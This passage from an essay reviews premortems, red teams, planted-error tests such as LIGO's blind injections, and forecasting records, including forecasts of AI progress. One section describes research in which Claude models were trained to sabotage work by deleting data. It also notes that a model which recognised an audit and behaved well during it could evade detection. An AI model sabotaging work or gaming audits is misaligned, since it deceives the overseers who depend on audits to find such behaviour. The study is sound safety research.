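The other study concerned students' exams, where forecasts can soon be checked against results. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students who listed reasons they might do badly in an exam overcame both their overconfidence and the planning fallacy. But Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried to replicate the result and could not. This leaves the best evidence of improved accuracy in doubt, though one failed replication does not settle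 the question.

Real development teams have also found many problems without changing much. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project to make a computer game. In an early premortem, the teams listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, with too many levels or branching stories, yet few teams scaled back their designs. The study had no comparison group, so the premortem may still have helped in other ways.

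### What organisations have recorded

The longest record comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina where contractors treat radioactive waste. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. Sessions took around three hours, and participants identified 1,232 risks in total, or about 32 per session. For projects that later completed a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem, and the rest came from later reviews of each part of the project.

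EFCOG concluded that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques. The 74% figure does not show this, because the premortem came first and whichever method is used first will find the obvious risks. The later reviews found about the same proportions of serious and minor risks as the premortem did. EFCOG's review also did not compare the listed risks with what happened to the projects. Other nuclear sites, including Sellafield in Britain, have since adopted premortems.

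The contractors could have made that comparison. If a team gives each of 34 independent risks a 2% chance, it is predicting a roughly 50% chance that at least one will occur (1 − 0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50). Across 1,232 such risks, about 25 should occur. If 100 did, the teams were overconfident, and if only five did, they overestimated the risks. Once a team assigns a probability to each risk on its premortem list, someone can score the list as a forecast.

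Some organisations prefer to keep no written list. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in the US government, warn that news of one could leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a strategy. They also worry that participants might use the exercise to water down a plan or delay it in a futile effort to remove all risk. They have therefore held premortems quietly, in trusted groups and "without a written record". Keeping no record may encourage people to speak frankly, but it prevents the team from rereading its list every few months and anyone from checking later who was right.

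*The policy premortem* describes a case close to the AI industry, a 2019 workshop that Goranson and Satiani held at Carnegie Mellon University with X, the technology laboratory formerly called Google X. Students imagined a future in which four hypothetical products had failed, explained why each one failed, and wrote policies to prevent the failures. The workshop provides very little evidence about AI companies because the products were imaginary and the participants were students rather than staff judging their own systems.

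### Exercises for one person

Researchers have tested simpler exercises on questions with known answers, which make accuracy easy to measure. One of the oldest is considering the opposite, which means writing down reasons why one's answer might be wrong. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence* describes experiments that compared this with listing missing information that would help to settle the question. Among people who did neither, average confidence exceeded the share of questions they got right by 24 percentage points. Considering the opposite reduced this gap to 18 points, and listing missing information reduced it to 16.

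Both reductions were measured, but most of the overconfidence remained. In a further experiment, listing unknowns lowered confidence only on topics where people were too sure, while considering the alternative also lowered it on topics where they were not. A premortem resembles considering the alternative, because people give reasons why the plan failed however sound it is. However, nobody in these experiments was judging their own project.

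Ranges for unknown quantities have proved harder to correct. In *Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016) asked 110 students in Turin to estimate quantities such as the area of Italy. After giving their ranges, some students tried to explain how the true value could lie outside them. Others considered a hypothetical bet in which they would lose €100 if the true value was below their lowest value and win €1 otherwise. Anyone who thinks the chance of losing is above about 1% should refuse this bet, and students who refused had to widen their range.

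The students changed only about a third of their ranges. Half of the true values fell outside their 90% ranges, when only a tenth should have, and the exercises made no overall difference. A different bet, on whether the truth was above or below the student's middle estimate, did somewhat better. Ferretti and colleagues call it quite effective, but the benefit depended on how they had first asked for the estimates. With one method, 106 revisions moved toward the truth and 57 away, while with the other, 95 moved toward it and 96 away.

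Hu and Simmons found that participants usually became more confident after writing out a full probability distribution. In three of their experiments, they also tried ways of lowering confidence, but these either had no effect or increased it.

A much simpler exercise did improve accuracy among professionals. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability judgements by almost 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty countries, all NATO members or partners. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. Before making their judgements, a random subset spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better).

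In those two minutes, the officials learned the record of people like themselves, which is a form of the outside view, and did not imagine any failure. Stating less certainty accounted for 91% of their improvement. The correction was still small, since they would have scored 0.250 by answering 50% to every question. The same advice would probably harm a group that is already too cautious, such as the Canadian intelligence analysts.

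The officials' answers suggest another reason to distrust lower confidence as a measure of a premortem's success. Some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. People apparently find reasons to believe whichever possibility they are asked about. Since people in a premortem are asked only about failure, a team may lose some confidence because of the question's wording rather than flaws in its plan.

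## Devil's advocates, red teams and planted errors

A premortem makes every member of a team a critic for about an hour. An organisation can instead give the job to one person or a separate group. People often use "red teaming" to cover four different practices. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal whatever they believe. A sincere dissenter argues against it because they think it is wrong. Some red teams attack a plan or a belief, for example by arguing that an intelligence agency has misjudged an enemy. Others attack a system, as hackers do when a bank pays them to break into its network. A company can test its systems this way every day without anyone questioning what its managers believe about them.

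### Assigned and sincere dissent

In a typical laboratory test of devil's advocacy, participants read an expert's recommendation, and some also read a devil's advocate's critique, before making a prediction or a business decision. In dialectical inquiry, a related technique, the critic also proposes an opposing plan. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, combined the results of such experiments in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise concluded from earlier research that groups using either technique did better than groups given only an expert's advice.

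This is better evidence than a longer list of objections, because participants in some of the experiments predicted numbers that the researchers could check. But the participants were judging someone else's proposal and had no reason to defend it. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of teams and found that those that disagreed more about their tasks performed worse on average. Teams may argue more because they are doing badly, so this finding does not show that criticism does harm.

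Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. In 2001 she and her colleagues published two experiments comparing the two. As she explains in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the critics followed a script, so participants heard the same arguments either from someone who seemed to believe them or from someone playing a role.

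In the first experiment, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In the second, Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They told some participants that the devil's advocate believed the assigned argument, told others that the advocate did not, and told the rest nothing about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent worked better than all three versions. Announcing that someone is playing a role may be enough to make listeners discount the objections, even if the person believes them.

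These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. Nemeth measured only the ideas people had, so her experiments do not show that sincere dissent improves calibration. An organisation that wants sincere dissent has to find people who already disagree, as the US government tried to do in 1976.

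### Team B and the choice of critics

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies regularly produced secret forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces, and they made large errors in both directions. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built. In December 1957 the agencies expected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but in 1961 there were four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but there were 1,371.

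By 1975, members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the forecasts still understated the threat. They proposed giving outside experts the agencies' secret data and asking for a rival assessment. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. Three groups of outsiders examined Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the group on objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), Bush selected outsiders "not known for underestimating the Soviet threat".

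Garthoff checked Team B's claims against the later record:

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| SS-16 mobile missile | The official forecast of a small programme was too low | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Military effort | Growing relentlessly, with no limit from the civilian economy | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending, and did not raise it for nine years |
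| Military superiority | The Soviet Union might expect to reach it within ten years and challenge the West directly | Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

Team B also considered it ominous that the agencies had found no indication that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. Failing to find evidence of a programme should make it seem at least slightly less likely to exist, unless the search had no chance of finding any. Critics who take both evidence and its absence as signs of danger cannot learn from any discovery that they are wrong.

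Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He is not a neutral judge, because he had worked on the official estimates and on arms control negotiations, but the number of bombers can be checked independently of his opinions. The official forecasts from 1978 to 1985 were also too alarming. Even their lowest figures for Soviet warheads were too high, so moving them toward Team B's view would have increased the error.

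Team B looked right about Soviet missile accuracy for several years. Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than American analysts had expected, so official estimates of accuracy rose toward Team B's. Analysts did not realise until 1983 that these estimates were too high.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticised the selection of Team B's members. They represented only one segment of opinion, and the committee thought this had determined the outcome in advance. The committee did not judge who was right about the Soviet Union.

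The verdict of a team chosen this way carries little information. Suppose a panel of hawks has a 95% chance of concluding that the agencies underestimate the threat if they do, and a 90% chance if they don't. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the agencies underestimate the threat should then raise that estimate only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If a more open-minded panel has an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion when it is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the same verdict should raise the reader's estimate to 80%. A one-sided panel may still find valuable evidence, which readers should judge separately from its conclusion.

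The committee also found that the agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious members of Team B, who spent much of their effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one. But the two technical groups had a real exchange with the official analysts, and the committee considered their contribution constructive. A critic's general outlook may have less influence on narrow technical questions.

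Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report with a sympathetic introduction, which lists analytical pitfalls such as rivalry between agencies and looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation. Critics can be right about an organisation's methods even if their own forecasts are wrong, but Team B's way of reading the evidence did not produce better forecasts on the points that Garthoff could check.

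The agencies had underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s, so adding pessimists may have looked like a sensible correction. People who commission a red team usually suspect a particular error and are likely to choose critics who suspect the same one. The committee recommended that future panels represent a broad range of views. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C", because Team B did not foresee a Soviet leader like Gorbachev.

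### Measuring whether a check finds errors

When a red team reports that it found nothing serious, there may be nothing to find, or the team may have searched badly. A planted-error test helps tell these apart by putting a known fault or false signal into a process to see whether its checks find it. Suppose an engineering firm plants ten faults in a design, and its reviewers find eight of them along with 20 real ones. They found 80% of the planted faults, so they probably found about 80% of the real ones too. That implies about 25 real faults, of which the reviewers missed about five.

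The calculation works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. People can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that reviewers would catch kinds of fault nobody anticipated. The test measures false alarms only if it also includes cases with nothing wrong.

### LIGO's false discovery

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that Einstein predicted in 1916, and in 2010 nobody had detected one directly. The LIGO collaboration, with detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, and the Virgo collaboration, with one in Italy, were looking for them together. Some earlier experiments had overstated their claims. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, the physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein explain that the collaborations wanted to work out, before emotions were running high, how to confirm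 a discovery.

In autumn 2009 the LIGO and Virgo collaborations agreed on a blind test. A handful of members could secretly add false signals to the coming data, or add none. To add one, they would nudge one of the hanging masses whose separation each detector measures, then record the details in a sealed envelope. The nudges left traces in separate data channels, which everyone else promised not to check. Katsavounidis (2021) explains in *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”* that the analysts had to write a finished paper on anything they found, and would submit it unchanged if the envelope was empty.

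On 16 September 2010, an automatic alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. The data contained a "chirp", the rising signal that two dense stars or black holes should produce as they spiral together. Nine researchers in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for half an hour, decided it looked valid, and sent robotic telescopes to search for a matching flash of light, but the telescopes found none. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they named it the Big Dog.

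Over the next six months, they tried to explain it away. To find out how often noise could produce such a signal, they shifted one detector's record against the other's in steps of five seconds, so that any remaining match had to be a coincidence. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that repeating this with four months of data gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. The teams concluded that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years. This figure covered only chance coincidences and could not rule out a fake signal or a fault that affected both detectors at once.

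Hundreds of colleagues argued over the paper's wording, including whether its title should claim a "detection" or only "evidence". On 14 March 2011, about 300 of them met in Arcadia, California, and another hundred joined by video. According to LIGO's account of the meeting, they voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce a first detection. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened the envelope, which showed that the signal was fake.

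The analysts had found the only signal of this type planted during that run. They had concluded that it came from two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but the injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. Both mismatches arose because the injection team had used old software with an outdated model and a sign error.

An earlier test went less well. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes a false signal in data from the run that ended in 2007. The signal coincided with strong ground vibration in Louisiana, so a filter for noisy data removed it from the analysts' main list. The organisers revealed the answer before the analysts had checked the events the filter had removed, so nobody knows whether they would have found it.

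It is harder to tell whether the 2010 test corrected anyone's confidence. The physicists voted on whether the evidence was sufficient but gave no probability that the signal was real, so their confidence can't be scored against the outcome. Kanner and Weinstein believe that the possibility of a fake restrained the enthusiasts and forced sceptics to take the signal seriously. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, the collaborations reused the checklist from 2010, and the two physicists remember a surprising calm. That discovery held up, but the collaborations might have handled it just as well without the 2010 test.

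The tests also had drawbacks. Katsavounidis reports that they took up people's time and disrupted publication schedules, and he warns that analysts may search less eagerly if any discovery could be a fake. A false signal can also mislead later researchers if nobody keeps a proper record of it. In *GW070605* (2026), Fong, Cannon and colleagues reanalysed LIGO's old data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. They calculated that noise would produce such a strong signal about once in 1.2 billion years. The signal turned out to be an artificial one that was missing from the public list.

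### Saboteurs planted among language models

AI researchers can plant a fault in a model through training. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this for an "auditing game", in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues then used such a game to test the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a new Claude model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026).

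One test used five versions of a Claude model. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but had no training in hiding it. The other two were benign. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to work out from the results which models were saboteurs.

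Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, so his average Brier score was at worst about 0.10 (lower is better). The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The game exposed a weakness in the audit that Anthropic could not have found by auditing a model whose intentions nobody knew.

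Three out of three is a small sample. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out than they would be in a real audit. On the other hand, Bowman knew he was playing a game in which some models might be saboteurs, and he may have read more suspiciously than he would in a routine audit. Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that do not hide what they are doing. A model that recognised the audit and behaved well during it would be much harder to catch.

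### Red teams inside AI companies

Most red teaming at AI companies targets models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, stress-tests AI systems to find out what they can do. Its results may contradict what the company believes, but testing a model is different from asking someone to show that the company's plans or risk estimates are wrong.

Anthropic gave that second task to its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which it formed in early 2024 to look for ways the company's safety methods and tests could fail. Hubinger, the team's leader, explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024) that company policy requires internal feedback on reports about what new models can do and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The team looks for holes in these reports before the chief executive and another senior officer make their decisions.

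In October 2025 the team published a review of a risk report, a document in which an AI company makes its case for how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the reviewers had the same information as the report's writers, checked the report's facts and did their own analysis. They disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion, as did METR, an outside nonprofit that had read the internal review in draft.

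Besides changing the wording, the exercise led Bowman and colleagues to substantially revise their list of ways a model could cause harm. While gathering evidence, they also discovered that a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the dangers on the list. The exercise also led Anthropic to change its training to make models' written reasoning a more reliable guide to what they are doing.

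These repairs are useful, but they do not measure whether the company's confidence became more accurate, because "very low" is not a probability and nobody can score it. The agreement between the two reviews is also weaker evidence than if they had been independent, since both relied on information from Anthropic and METR had seen the other team's draft. The Stress-Testing team works for the company it criticises, which gives its members unusual access but also some of the same assumptions and interests as the people they review.

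Anthropic has since had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. Its review called the section it examined largely faithful but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not fully address them before releasing the report.

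A model can read far more internal material in 24 minutes than a person can, which could help it notice omissions. But a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models has a conflict of interest, which the review acknowledged in its opening. The model may also share the faults that the report is supposed to assess. Anthropic could test such a reviewer by planting false statements and omissions in drafts and counting how many it finds.

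### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Funders have also paid outsiders to attack their beliefs. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed largely by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities about AI and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed them. It put the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most intellectual work) at 15%, assuming such AI is developed by 2070. An entrant who moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000.

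The fund had stated its initial view and how far that view would have to shift, so outsiders could have seen whether the contest changed it. But FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund's staff resigned, so the contest never produced a result.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One of the six winning essays estimated the danger from comparable past events, much like a reference class forecast. Another argued that a widely feared form of AI deception was less than 1% likely by default.

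An open contest keeps sponsors from picking critics who already agree with them, as happened with Team B, but the sponsors still pick the winners. Open Philanthropy's judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and liked some entries for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. This suggests that they rewarded good criticism even when it did not persuade them. They published no probabilities from before and after the contest, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the judges' minds or made their estimates more accurate.

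## Scored forecasts, prediction markets and adversarial forecasting

Forecasting tournaments record the kind of probabilities that Open Philanthropy's essay contest lacked. Participants estimate how likely clearly defined events are to happen by a certain date, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. Prediction markets get similar forecasts by having people bet. In adversarial forecasting, people with opposing views give probabilities on the same questions, argue about them, and later learn whose were closer.

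### How scores and prices reward honesty

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. It is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. The two scores treat near-certain forecasts differently. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, but the second forecaster's logarithmic penalty is twice as large. The Brier score therefore limits how much one overconfident forecast can hurt a long record, but it does little to show who is better at judging rare disasters.

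A badly designed prize can discourage honest forecasts. If only the top scorer wins, a forecaster who says 95% whenever she believes 60% will score worse on average but have a better chance of finishing first, because her honest rivals will all have similar scores.

In a typical prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to profit by buying at 70 cents, and buying pushes the price up. The price therefore serves as a forecast. If every trader bets to maximize the long-run growth of their money, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. For example, if one trader has $300 and believes the chance is 80%, and another has $100 and believes it is 40%, the price will be 70 cents. If the event happens, they end up with about $343 and $57, so the trader who was closer gains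 influence over the next price.

Prediction markets work poorly for distant events because money tied up in a contract until 2050 could earn interest elsewhere. They cannot be used to estimate the probability of human extinction because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

### Training, teams and averages

The largest test of scored forecasting began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, started a four-year tournament on world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned many of them to different working conditions to measure the effect of each.

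Some volunteers received less than an hour of training in probability, including how to start a forecast from how often similar events had happened. Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Teams were also 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

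Each year the project also named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. According to Tetlock and Gardner, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than would be expected by chance.

These volunteers were well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that over three years the volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and that training measurably reduced the gap.

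The project gained further accuracy by combining forecasts and then pushing the average away from 50%:

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1, chosen from past results. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The formula moves the average away from 50% because people who each hold different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. If everyone in a field relies on the same evidence, this adjustment would make their shared overconfidence worse.

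The volunteers also had no stake in the events. Like weather forecasters, they were not judging their own work, so their results do not show that scoring would help engineers judge their own projects.

### Employees betting on their own company

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets run by Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company, in which employees forecast their own company's results. The markets had few traders, small prizes and participants who might want to influence the answer, but they still beat the companies' own experts. They reduced the average squared error by up to 25%, which means the typical error shrank by up to about 13%.

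The clearest flaw was optimism at Google, where employees overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company. In an earlier paper, the two economists and Justin Wolfers found that new employees were especially optimistic and that the bias grew on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to trade alike, which might let the same errors spread through an office.

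The biases generally shrank over time, as experienced and previously successful traders bet against them and less skilled traders dropped out. This is some of the best evidence that scoring can correct people's judgement of their own organisation's work. But the correction came partly from a change in who set the price, so it does not mean the optimists themselves learned. A better price also does not show that managers acted on it.

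### Scientists betting on results

Researchers have also bet on whether published findings in their own field would hold up. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, opened markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were repeating. The traders were fairly good at telling strong findings from weak ones. Final prices pointed to the right result in 71% of the 41 replications completed by the time of the paper, while a survey of the same traders beforehand was right in 58%. But the traders were too optimistic about the field as a whole. The average price implied that about 55% of the findings would replicate, and only 39% did.

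A 2020 brain imaging study found a larger error. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave the same scans of 108 people to 70 teams and asked each to test the same nine hypotheses. The share of teams reporting a positive result averaged 28% across the hypotheses and ranged from about 6% to 84%. Before the results were known, researchers traded on what those shares would be in two prediction markets, one for team members, who had worked with the data, and one for outsiders. Traders in both markets expected more than twice as many positive results as the teams found.

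Knowing the data helped the team members rank the nine hypotheses by likelihood almost perfectly, but it did not correct their belief that positive results are common. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, which may explain why people inside and outside the teams made the same mistake.

### Forecasts of AI before 2025

People forecasting AI have mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of how well the best AI system would do on several standard tests a year later. The best score on MATH, a test of competition problems, was then about 7%. Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting* (2022) that the median forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, far above what the forecasters had thought plausible. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge,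 they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress in resisting deliberately altered images, however, was slightly slower than forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, then held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They forecast threats to humanity, and also nearer events so that the institute could check their accuracy. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

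The worst miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to this and to three test results:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
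| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. If AI had missed the gold medal, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. The superforecasters' answer had the better expected score if the true chance of gold was below about 5.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. One surprising result cannot establish that the chance was higher. The other three misses make that much more likely, but all four shared a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

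Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the machines removed 10,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

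Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat either a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Such rules do well when most questions concern slow-moving quantities or rare events, as many of these did. They are still a useful minimum standard, because a panel of experts that cannot beat them adds little on those questions.

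Participants' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the risks by 2100, so it did not show whose views on long-term danger to trust, as the institute had hoped it would. The most accurate participants included both optimists and pessimists about AI.

### A year of forecasts with a fixed deadline

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly junior and unusually worried about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, compared their median forecasts with the results:

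| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

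These forecasters were close on most of the tests, with errors in both directions, but expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which was several months old. But many respondents had also assumed that the combined revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

Respondents were less accurate about danger. In three separate questions, they forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risk in cybersecurity, weapons such as biological ones, and autonomous action. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are very few. They also expected public concern about technology to rise more than it did.

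Other forecasters have also had trouble predicting developments outside the technology itself. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known 2021 forecast of life in 2026 and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Forecasters can extend a trend in test scores, but they rarely have an equivalent for politics.

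### The LEAP panel and the Millennium Prize Problems

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

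One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Only one had been solved when the panel answered in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within fifteen months. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and within 88 hours they had proved that the equations can break down under extreme conditions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns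 the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A day later, after several independent programs had checked the statement and the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both were correct.

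If LEAP counts either result, the 10% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.81, the 20% forecast 0.64 and the 60% forecast 0.16. Other forecasters were no closer. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2025, 21 users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date of December 2059 for anyone to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

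The reasons LEAP's panellists gave for their answers help explain the error. Many with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. A steady rate of one per 25 years gives a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the median forecasts. This method of forecasting from similar past cases failed because the record described human mathematicians. Panellists with high forecasts looked instead at how quickly AI was improving on mathematical tests. Some with low forecasts replied that contest problems need only known techniques, whereas the prize problems needed deep new ideas, which they doubted current AI could produce.

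The experts disagreed widely, so the median hides some much better forecasts. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030.

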